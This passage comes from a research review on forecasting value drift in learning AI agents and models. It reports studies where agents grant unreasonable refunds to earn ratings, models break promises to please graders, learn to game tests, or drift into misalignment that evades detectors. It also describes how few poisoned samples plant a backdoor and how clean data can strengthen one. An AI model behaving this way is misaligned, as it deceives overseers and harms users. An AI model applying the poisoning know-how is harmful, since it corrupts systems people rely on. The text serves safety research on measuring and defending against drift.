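Annotators then read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into a harmful one. Most of the memories were instructions for completing tasks and didn't cover when to stop. But in some cases, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the household tasks. Those cases look like drift in the table, but the agent had become more capable, and its propensities may not have changed.

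When the memory grew during use, the researchers tested the household agents every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and it stayed above its starting level for every model. A straight line fitted to the first few tests would have predicted far too much drift.

The plateau may occur because the agent reads only three memories at a time, however many it has stored. Once it has three relevant ones for most tasks, a larger store changes which ones it reads but not how many. Consistent with this, agents behaved less safely when Zhao and colleagues let them read more memories per task.

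The plateau may not be flat. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. Zhao and colleagues read this as a continuing decline in safety. However, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a three-point rise in one model is weak evidence for a slow climb.

The plateau also depended on what the agent was doing. In another experiment, GPT-4o's memory included records of harmful tasks it had carried out, and attack success kept rising throughout the run. Adding records of refusals limited the rise, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A tester who watched the agent only during harmless use would not have seen these changes in attack success.

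### A collapse after fifty quiet rounds

A single event can also change an agent with a memory. In Shao and colleagues' 100-round simulation of a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, safety was stable for the first 50 rounds but had collapsed by the test at round 60. The logs show that the collapse started with a customer's unreasonable refund request between those two tests. The agent granted it, and the customer gave a high rating. The agent concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began to act on this.

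The test used only ten queries, so each score could move only in steps of ten points, and it covered one run of one agent. Still, the mechanism is plausible. The agent's safety depended on whether a particular interaction had happened yet, not on how many it had had. A forecaster would do better to estimate how often such requests arrive, including deliberate ones from attackers, than to fit a trend to the rounds when little changed.

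### Sudden onset and rebound

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in other areas too. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may also give hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Some have reported that it appears abruptly and that training on a little good data reverses it just as quickly.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested both claims on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, using 6,000 questions that each had a good and a bad answer. Every 25 steps, they checked its replies to eight harmless questions.

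Misaligned replies jumped soon after training on the risky advice began, but the underlying change may have been gradual. A reply counted as misaligned only if an AI judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a smooth fall in scores from 60 to 20 would register as a jump. The paper warns that coarse measures can have this effect. Earlier work had also reported an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao and colleagues found such a turn in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, so it didn't reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

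The recovery was even less robust. At first, the model seemed to return to normal after just 40 good examples and stayed well behaved when the risky training resumed. Then the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could go wrong again. The apparent recovery of the model's values was partly an effect of the length of its training answers.

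These models showed little change on a standard test made up of harmful requests, but they had learned to give harmful answers to innocent questions. A tester who tracked only refusals could have missed the drift.

Rao and colleagues describe an argument by Ji and colleagues that safety training is "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to its behaviour before safety training. The pull is stronger in models that are larger or have more pretraining data. Drift would then be a form of mean reversion, with the pretrained model as the resting level. Ordinary data would pull the model away from the state in which it was released, whereas honest data in the running average pulled the detector back towards its released state. Drift would be fast at first and slow down as the model approached its old behaviour, but the slowdown would not keep the model safe if that behaviour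 was unsafe.

Further safety training can restore safety lost during fine-tuning, though not always completely. In one of Shao and colleagues' models, the share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 64% to 59.5% after self-training, then rose to 62.75% after a short round of safety training.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

For a running average, the attacker's share v capped the expected drift, and adding honest data lowered the cap. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) got a quite different result for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

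Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 documents was enough at every size, but planting 100 was not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, yet the attack was no less effective.

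Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula they fitted to these results, an attack on a dataset 100 times as large requires only about three more poisoned examples.

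*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that in fine-tuned Llama models, the attack success rate with the trigger rose quickly once there were more than about 50 poisoned examples, then levelled off at around 80%. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Testing a model after its first 20 poisoned examples could therefore reveal very little, even with the trigger, which a monitor wouldn't have in practice.

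Clean data probably do little to dilute a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger, and even a million ordinary conversations without the trigger don't train the model to respond to it differently. In contrast, every genuine refusal in the training data counteracts a general loss of refusals. The near-constant number for backdoors is therefore a poor guide to how much hostile data it takes to make a model less safe in general. There is less evidence about this broader drift. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports substantial misalignment in Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles text and images, when 10% of the training mixture was harmful.

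The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions, which is harder to learn than producing gibberish. When 0.01% or less of the training text for a 4-billion-parameter model was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training. Yet 0.01% of that text is roughly 10 million tokens, more than 20 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

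At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor rarely worked until the model had learned to follow instructions. Right after pretraining, only 0.2% of prompts triggered it at least once in 32 tries, so a test at that point would have found almost nothing. After instruction training, the figure was 22.5%, perhaps because the model could not carry out the harmful actions before then. The experiment used a single training run for each setting.

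Souly and colleagues found that poisoned data worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When it all came at the start, later clean training gradually removed the effect, leaving almost none after 100,000 clean examples. In a separate experiment on a partly pretrained model, the effect faded roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, so a line fitted to the early recovery would have predicted a clean model much too soon.

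An attacker might prevent this recovery by repeatedly adding small amounts of poisoned data to a system that keeps learning. These experiments don't show whether that would work, because each used a single stretch of training, whereas a deployed learner might go through thousands of updates, with tests and occasional resets in between.

### When clean data make the poison stronger

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered 72% of Michael's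 questions in German and none of anyone else's.

The clean lists help because they resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German-speaking author. The clean lists show that number lists alone don't, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength S of the learned behaviour is

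$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), they have no effect.

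The formula also implies that a model won't learn the behaviour from too few poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples. The formula only partly explains the results, because Gemma-3-4b-it learned the behaviour without any clean data when it had enough poisoned lists.

With the total held at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all or none of it was. The effect on misbehaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a test, together with a prompt that asked for this behaviour. Under that prompt, 15.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when these examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, compared with 6.7% when they made up all of it.

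A forecast therefore can't always use v as a measure of danger. Halving the attacker's share by adding honest users can strengthen a behaviour tied to a trigger. A tester who trains a copy of the model on a suspicious batch alone may wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

### Testing a straight-line forecast

One published curve is detailed enough for a small test of linear extrapolation. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on 330 requests after every two weight updates. The rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

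Suppose a tester had only the first third of this record, the scores at zero and two updates. The slope is 10.45 points per update, so the straight-line forecast for the sixth is

$$1.5 + 6 \times 10.45 = 64.2\%.$$

The measured value was almost 24 points higher than the forecast. Sampling error can't explain the miss, because the measured value lies above the forecast's 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The table also includes two other methods for extending a trend: a damped line, whose slope shrinks by a tenth every two updates, and a straight line in log-odds.

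| Forecast from the first two scores | After 4 updates | After 6 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| Damped line (φ = 0.9) | 41.2% | 58.1% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Measured | 76.4% | 87.9% |

Damping, which works well for sales figures, made the forecast worse because the drift was still speeding up. The log-odds line came closest because it bends roughly as this curve does, but it overshot. Its interval for the sixth update, about 94% to nearly 100%, also excludes the measured value.

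The straight line would have been most misleading about when compliance would cross the tolerance limit L. If L had been 50%, the line would have put the crossing between the fourth and fifth updates, but after the fourth the model was already complying with three quarters of the requests.

More data wouldn't necessarily have helped. A line through the scores at two and four updates rises 27 points per update and predicts 130% for the sixth. That is too high because the curve was about to flatten, whereas the first line was too low because the curve was about to steepen.

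This test covers one attack on one model, with four measurements, and the drift is much faster than anyone would expect from ordinary use. A linear forecast would probably have been more accurate for Shao and colleagues' self-training runs. For their customer-service agent, however, a line fitted to the first third of the record would have been flat and predicted no change. The forecast in this test reached only four updates beyond a record of two, whereas a developer who tests an assistant after 1,000 interactions may want to know about the next million.

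## Modelling drift as a random process

A straight-line extrapolation gives a single drift score for each horizon H, but developers need the probability that drift reaches the tolerance limit L before H. Random-process models give this probability by treating each interaction as a small random step. They differ in what else they assume changes the agent's values.

In the four models below, D starts at zero and is positive in the harmful direction. It is measured in units of the tolerance limit, so L = 1. Each step has a standard deviation σ of 0.01, so a typical interaction moves D by 1% of the limit.

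### A random walk

In the simplest model, the steps add up and nothing pulls the system back:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The step $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and doesn't depend on earlier steps. The mean of D therefore stays at zero. Its standard deviation grows as σ√t, because the variances of independent steps add. With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000.

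The chance of crossing follows from a symmetry. Once a walk has reached L, it is equally likely to end above L or below it. Twice as many histories therefore touch the limit as end beyond it:

$$P(T \le H) \approx 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{H}}\right)\right]$$

Here T is the first-passage time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of crossing the limit is 0.16% within 1,000 steps, 32% within 10,000 and 92% within a million. Half of the systems that cross within 10,000 steps are back under the limit by step 10,000.

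### A steady push

Now suppose that each step also moves the system by a fixed amount b, the same slope that a straight-line forecast uses:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

The mean is now bt and the standard deviation is still σ√t. With b = 0.001, a tenth of a typical step, D is 0.1 ± 0.1 after 100 steps (one standard deviation either way). A pure walk would be at 0.1 or higher at step 100 about 16% of the time, so the push is hard to tell from noise. After 10,000 steps, D is 10 ± 1 and the push is obvious.

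The chance of crossing is

$$P(T \le H) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{bH - L}{\sigma\sqrt{H}}\right) + e^{2bL/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-L - bH}{\sigma\sqrt{H}}\right).$$

This gives 56% within 1,000 steps and 99% within 2,000. The average crossing time is L/b, or 1,000 steps.

The system may cross the limit before a tester detects the push. The best estimate of the push, b, is the total displacement divided by the number of steps, with a standard error of σ/√t. Taking snapshots more often improves the estimate of σ but not of b, because the estimate of b depends only on the first and last values. A tester needs about 780 steps to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this push from zero, and by then there is a 27% chance that the system has crossed the limit.

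Most of the forecast error also comes from uncertainty about the push. After 100 steps, the slope is uncertain by 0.001 per step, which adds up to about 10 over the next 9,900 steps, while future randomness adds only about 1.

### A pull towards a resting level

In a mean-reverting process, each step also removes a fraction γ of the current drift:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)D_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

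The push and the pull balance where γD = b, so the mean levels off at b/γ:

$$E(D_t) = \frac{b}{\gamma}\left[1 - (1-\gamma)^t\right], \qquad \mathrm{SD}(D_t) \to s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\gamma - \gamma^2}}$$

With a pull of 1% per step, the same push that carried the walk to 10 leaves it fluctuating around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The running average with a limited attacker is a process of this kind, with b = v/n and γ = (1 − v)/n.

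The drift still fluctuates, so it can cross a limit that lies above its resting level. Let x be the distance from the resting level to L, measured in standard deviations s. For distant limits,

$$P(T \le H) \approx 1 - e^{-H/\tau}, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\gamma x}\,e^{x^2/2}.$$

In the example, L is almost 13 standard deviations from the resting level, and the average wait τ is around 10³⁶ steps. If L were 0.3, it would be less than 3 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing within 10,000 steps would be about three quarters. (The formula gives 88%, which is too high because the limit is so close.) The resting level therefore has to be several standard deviations below the limit for a crossing to be unlikely.

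Nobody should take a figure like 10³⁶ literally. It assumes that very large steps practically never happen.

### Rare jumps

The last model has no small steps at all. With probability p per interaction, something changes the system by a large amount J:

$$D_{t+1} = \begin{cases} D_t + J & \text{with probability } p\\ D_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mean is pJt and the standard deviation is about J√(pt). If one jump is enough to reach the limit, the chance of crossing is

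$$P(T \le H) = 1 - (1-p)^H \approx 1 - e^{-pH}.$$

With J = 1 and p = 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one jump within 10,000 steps is 63%. A single step has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as in the random walk. But after 100 steps the walk has typically moved about 0.1 from zero, while the jump process has a 99% chance of still being at exactly zero. A record without jumps puts only a loose upper limit on p.

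The customer-service agent that collapsed after one refund request behaved like this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a jump in which an AI instance takes up an ambitious long-term goal. A single jump might be enough to spread the goal, because the instance could pass it to others through persistent memory or online learning. When agents share a memory, their interactions therefore count together. If 1,000 such agents have 10,000 interactions each, a jump with a one in ten million chance per interaction has a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

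The table compares the four models. The ranges are one standard deviation.

| Process | D after 100 steps | D after 10,000 steps | Chance of reaching L = 1 within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 1 | 32% |
| Walk with a push of 0.001 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 10 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| Same push, with a pull of 1% | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.1 ± 0.07 | Almost 0% |
| Jumps of size 1, one in 10,000 steps | 0.01 ± 0.1 (usually exactly 0) | 1 ± 1 | 63% |

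### Why short records rarely tell a walk from a slow pull

Two systems with no push, one a pure walk and the other with a pull of 1% per step, have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.07 after 100 steps. A single record of that length isn't enough to tell which system produced it. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.07.

The usual test is to plot each change in D against the level just before it. If there is a pull, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, so the slope of the fitted line is about −γ. The slope's standard error is roughly √(2γ/t). With γ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the standard error is 0.014, which is larger than the pull. The pull is twice its standard error only after 8/γ steps, or 800 in this case.

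Even 800 steps is optimistic, because two errors make a random walk look as if it were reverting to a mean. First, any points after the highest one in a finite record must be lower, so even a pure walk tends to give a slightly negative slope. Second, measurement noise has the same effect, because a snapshot that scores too high by luck will usually be followed by a lower score even if the system hasn't changed. A tester who ignores these errors will too often find a pull back toward the mean and be falsely reassured.

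### How an attacker turns noise into a push

In a random walk, harmful and harmless steps cancel on average because nobody chooses their direction. An attacker can choose. If the attacker controls a share v of the interactions and makes each one a typical-sized step towards harm, the push is

$$b = v\sigma.$$

A 10% share gives the push of 0.001 in the example, which raises the chance of crossing within 10,000 steps from 32% to nearly 100%. A 1% share raises it to 67%.

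The record before the attack gives a good estimate of σ, the size of the steps the attacker can use, but no information about b.

A pull of 1% per step limits how far an attacker can shift the values. The attacker with 10% of the interactions raises the resting level only to 0.1, and would need all of them to raise it to 1. If the harm comes from jumps, an attacker who knows what triggers a jump can set one off deliberately, so the probability p of one occurring by chance no longer matters.

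### Stable levels in conversations

*Drift No More?* fits the mean-reverting model to scripted and simulated conversations. In its controlled test, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules on format, tone and length, while the instructions over eight turns increasingly contradicted those rules. The drift score was the divergence between each model's next-token predictions and those of GPT-4.1. The researchers then regressed each change in divergence on its current level.

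Without reminders of the original rules, the slopes for three models, including GPT-4.1, were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. A slope of −1 means a pull of 100% per turn, so a deviation in one turn disappears by the next. But unrelated readings scattered around a fixed level would also give a slope of −1, and the fitted line would explain half the variance in the changes. The line actually explained 49% in two of the three fits.

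The experiment is therefore decent evidence that divergence didn't build up over eight turns, but poor evidence for a force that gradually returns the model to a stable level. A slow push could easily have gone unnoticed, because the readings for the two Llama models scattered by 1 to 4 units around levels of about 15 and 20. The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders even contradicts a stable level, because its slope of −2.44 would make each deviation change sign and grow by 44% per turn.

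Reminding the agent of the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in simulated conversations with shops and airlines. But in the rewriting task, the fitted level for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders.

All of this concerns outputs, and a model can diverge from GPT-4.1's wording without becoming less honest. *Drift No More?* itself distinguishes the loss of context it measures from changes in a model's values.

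### Updates that partly undo one another

When training changes a model's internal representations, the four models need a small extension, because the change has many dimensions. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses an identity for the total change after several rounds. If $v_j$ is the change in round j,

$$\Big\|\sum_j v_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \|v_j\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} v_i\cdot v_j.$$

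If all the updates point the same way, drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If they are at right angles, the last term is zero and drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in a random walk. If they tend to oppose one another, they cancel.

Wu trained a large Qwen model on seven tasks in a row, each teaching it to inflect words in a different language, such as Northern Sami or Navajo. Wu applied the updates in one of three places: a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained throughout, or a new adapter for each task, merged into the model afterwards. After each round, Wu measured how far the model's representations of unrelated maths problems had moved from where they started, as a percentage of their original size.

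| Where the updates went | Drift after round 1 | Drift after round 7 | Drift if the same seven updates had been at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 25% | 26% | 69% |
| One adapter throughout | 46% | 97% | 130% |
| New adapter each round | 45% | 64% | 101% |

Later updates partly undid earlier ones in every case, most strongly in the lookup table. Linear extrapolation from the first round would have given drift of more than 300% for both adapter methods.

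The model with the lookup table appeared stable partly because its drift was measured on general maths problems, which rarely use the table entries that the language tasks changed. On inputs from the tasks it had already learned, it drifted by 39% on average, about as much as the model with a single adapter.

These are distances between representations, and they are a poor guide even to performance. The single adapter moved the maths representations furthest, yet the model became better at predicting the reference answers to those problems. The experiment also used one training seed, harmless data and no attacker. Its updates were unlikely to keep pointing in the same direction, because the training data was a sequence of different languages.

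Successive changes may well add up in one direction when the objective stays the same. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model learns from rewards for its answers, the dominant part of the weight change grows almost linearly. In tests on eight models, its direction and early growth were enough to predict the final update. Extrapolating that update made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. These results also concern weights and reasoning, not values. But an attacker with a fixed target resembles a fixed reward more than a sequence of unrelated language tasks, so it would be rash to assume that changes cancel out under attack.

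### Simulated societies with extremists

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, studied drift under deliberate pressure. They gave 104 language-model agents different personas, told a few of them to hold an extreme position whatever happened, and let them all talk for up to five rounds. After each round, the agents rated their attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. Drift was the average movement towards the extremists' position, compared with before the conversations.

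In a simulated election with five extremists, societies built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus moved by about 2.9 points in the first round and then stayed there. The society built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 2.5 points in the first round, then fell back to 1.1 in the second and 0.9 by the fifth. A tester who saw only the first round would have expected almost three times as much lasting drift in the Claude society as occurred.

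In a simulated financial crisis, DeepSeek's drift rose steadily over all five rounds to about 2.8 points. With one or five extremists, it was still rising noticeably when the simulation ended. In the election, DeepSeek's drift had reached its final level after one round, so the shape of the curve depends on the situation as well as the model.

The financial crisis results also cast doubt on whether the extremists caused the drift. Ten extremists produced hardly more drift than one, which doesn't fit a model where attackers push values in proportion to their share. Chen and colleagues measured drift from a survey taken before any interaction, and they had no comparison run without extremists. The ordinary agents might have panicked just from discussing the crisis among themselves.

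The ratings are closer to values than token probabilities are, but they are the stated attitudes of characters the models were playing, so they don't show that the models' own propensities changed.

### When chance decides and when a small bias does

When agents learn from one another, chance alone can also cause a lasting change. In Tanaka (2026), *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, language models repeatedly choose a name for something and remember what the others chose. Early choices are random, but each agent treats the choices it has seen as evidence, and eventually the whole group agrees on one name.

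With two possible names, the chance that the first one wins is approximately

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{mNh}{\alpha}.$$

Here N is the number of agents, h is a slight bias towards the first name, m is the number of names in each message, and α is how strongly a listener adjusts to it. With h = 0.01, m = 1 and α = 0.2, the favoured name wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8 and almost always in a group of 800.

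Tanaka found this pattern in experiments with GPT-4o. The winning name varied from run to run in groups of 8 agents, but "Cat" consistently beat "Dog" in groups of 800. The experiments used arbitrary names, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for values. If something similar does hold, a developer who tests a small group could mistake a weak bias for noise, and that bias would then decide the outcome in a large deployment.

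### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Developers test their systems and correct or discard those that misbehave, but this may not be enough to prevent drift. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that if developers select for alignment using fixed, unreliable tests, an aligned system will still generally become misaligned after enough modifications.

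The argument begins with an analogy to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of energy, and random motion destroys it. An aligned model is likewise an unusual arrangement of weights and memories, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. Testing opposes this drift, as a burner keeps a pot warm, but a fixed test may become less effective over time. Researchers see this when a language model trained for too long against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Systems that fail a test are corrected and can drift again, while systems with misalignment the test can't detect are left unchanged, so they accumulate.

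Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in their own argument. Hidden misalignment is also an unusual arrangement, since the system has to behave well enough to pass every test. Drift would favour it over alignment only under three conditions:

- Far more configurations of the weights are covertly misaligned than aligned, among those that do equally well in training.
- Training can move from the aligned configurations to the misaligned ones without passing through a stretch of worse performance.
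- After enough steps, training tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started.

They knew of no tests of these claims.

They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers replaced the misaligned agents they could detect with aligned ones that took their characteristics from the current population. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because agents that drifted quickly tended to get caught, leaving those that drifted slowly. Alignment therefore fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. When the initial population had fewer slow drifters, much more undetectable misalignment built up before drift slowed down.

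A second simulation, of ordinary gradient training, was less reassuring. Whenever a detector flagged misalignment, training made the model more aligned but also made the detector slightly easier to fool, so small random shifts towards misalignment could accumulate undetected. This stopped when fooling the detector weakened the model's other abilities enough.

Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either false or too slow to matter. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without any attempt to make it harmless or honest, mostly produced benign reasoning. In a small, inconclusive experiment, they fine-tuned two models on neutral instructions and then gave them chances to protect themselves by breaking the law. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned at first and then less so, which is not the pattern expected from steady drift.

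Readers raised further objections in the comments. One argued that breaking a model's fine-tuning would normally return it to the behaviour of the underlying pretrained model, which would be incoherent rather than directed at a harmful goal. That is mean reversion to an unsafe level, much like the "elastic" safety training that Ji and colleagues describe. The same commenter added that if training on task completion produces a coherent harmful goal, this isn't drift, because developers have trained the system for the wrong thing. Another reader suspected that misalignment grows with a model's capabilities rather than with the amount of fine-tuning. If so, the number of interactions t would be the wrong variable for a forecast.

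A third comment was that, based on the gradient simulation, a good detector is one that a model can't evade without becoming less capable. Such a detector would break the second of the three conditions.

### How training selects traits

The first commenter's distinction between drift and training on the wrong goal is less sharp than it looks, because a reward can spread traits that it doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off a model's answers, the change in its average level $T$ over one training step is

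$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which training changed that answer's probability. If the answers that become more likely also tend to be flattering, the model becomes more flattering, even though nobody rewarded flattery. The covariance plays the part of the push b, and it can change from step to step.

They tested the equation on a small Qwen model that learned to solve arithmetic problems. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. But calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a step only after it has happened. Using it to forecast drift requires an assumption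 about how the covariance will develop.

Even under a simple assumption, the drift seen in early updates would mislead a tester. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers show a harmful trait, and that each update raises the odds of such an answer by 5%. The share of such answers is still below 0.3% after 20 updates, but it reaches 50% after about 142 and passes 90% about 45 updates later. A straight line through the first 20 updates would predict 1.3% after 142.

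*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) is about why some traits have such an advantage. Teun van der Weij led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

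In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking at different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Ordinary tests can't reveal this trait, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore took two copies of the model from each stage and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

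Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. On average over 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend varied between tests.

This experiment comes closest of those in this section to measuring values, because it tests whose wishes a model follows when they conflict. It also shows why the average rate of a behaviour can be a bad drift score. Across the two copies, the average rate of broken promises rose only from 32% to 48%, while the influence of the grader's supposed wishes grew almost fivefold.

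The trend may not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

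## Stress tests and simulated deployments

A tester may need hundreds of interactions to tell a random walk from a slow pull, and a developer deciding on a release can't always wait that long. Engineers who need to know whether a part will last ten years have the same problem, so they stress it more than any customer will, see when it fails, and work out how long it would have lasted in normal use. Testers can do something similar with a learning agent by exposing it to more hostile inputs than it will meet after release.

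### Accelerated testing

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how long a chip will last at 55°C. Engineers put samples in an oven at 125°C (the stress level) and record when they fail. To convert the result, they need the acceleration factor A, the ratio of the life in normal use to the life under stress. For many failures caused by heat, they calculate it from the Arrhenius equation:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right]$$

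The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E measures how strongly the failure process depends on temperature. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, A is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven correspond to nearly nine years of use.

The conversion is valid only if the same mechanism causes the failure at both temperatures. If the oven melts a part that would never melt in use, the test makes the chip look worse than it is. Heat also drives out moisture, so a chip that would corrode in a damp room may survive the oven.

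For a learning agent, the stress level could be the attacker's share v, or how much the agent learns from each interaction. The acceleration factor is the number of interactions the agent takes to reach the tolerance limit L in deployment, divided by the number it takes in the test. The agent must drift for the same reason in the test and in deployment. Chip engineers can estimate E from long experience with similar chips, but there is no comparable record for learning agents.

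A safer option is to speed up use without changing the stress. A washing-machine maker can open and close a door every few seconds, and simulated users can get through three years of conversations much faster than a real person. This doesn't require an acceleration factor, but the simulated users have to behave like real ones. Any learning that runs on a schedule, such as nightly memory cleanup, has to speed up too.

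### How a denser attack misleads

The running average with a memory of n = 1,000 points shows what can go wrong. Suppose the operator expects 1% of inputs to be hostile and wants to know the drift after 10,000 inputs. To save time, a tester raises the hostile share to 10% and stops after 1,000 inputs. The test and the deployment would each contain about 100 hostile inputs, so the tester assumes an acceleration factor of ten and expects the same drift.

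The test gives an expected drift of 0.066 radii, but the slow attack produces only 0.010. The test overestimates the drift more than sixfold because honest data have much more time to pull the average back during the slow attack. If the tolerance limit were 0.05 radii, the expected drift would cross it after about 660 inputs in the test but never in deployment, so no finite acceleration factor could convert the test's crossing time into one for deployment.

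A filter could discard a batch of 100 inputs only if at least five look hostile, since a single suspicious input might come from an honest user. If the filter recognised all of the attacker's inputs and never suspected an honest one, it would discard about 98% of the batches in the dense attack but only 0.3% of those in the slow one.

| | Test: 10% hostile, 1,000 inputs | Deployment: 1% hostile, 10,000 inputs |
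|---|---|---|
| Expected drift without the filter | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Expected drift with the filter | 0.0008 | 0.010 |

With the filter, the test underestimates the drift by a factor of about 12. The filter barely affects the slow attack, but a tester who tried only the dense attack would conclude that the filter works almost perfectly.

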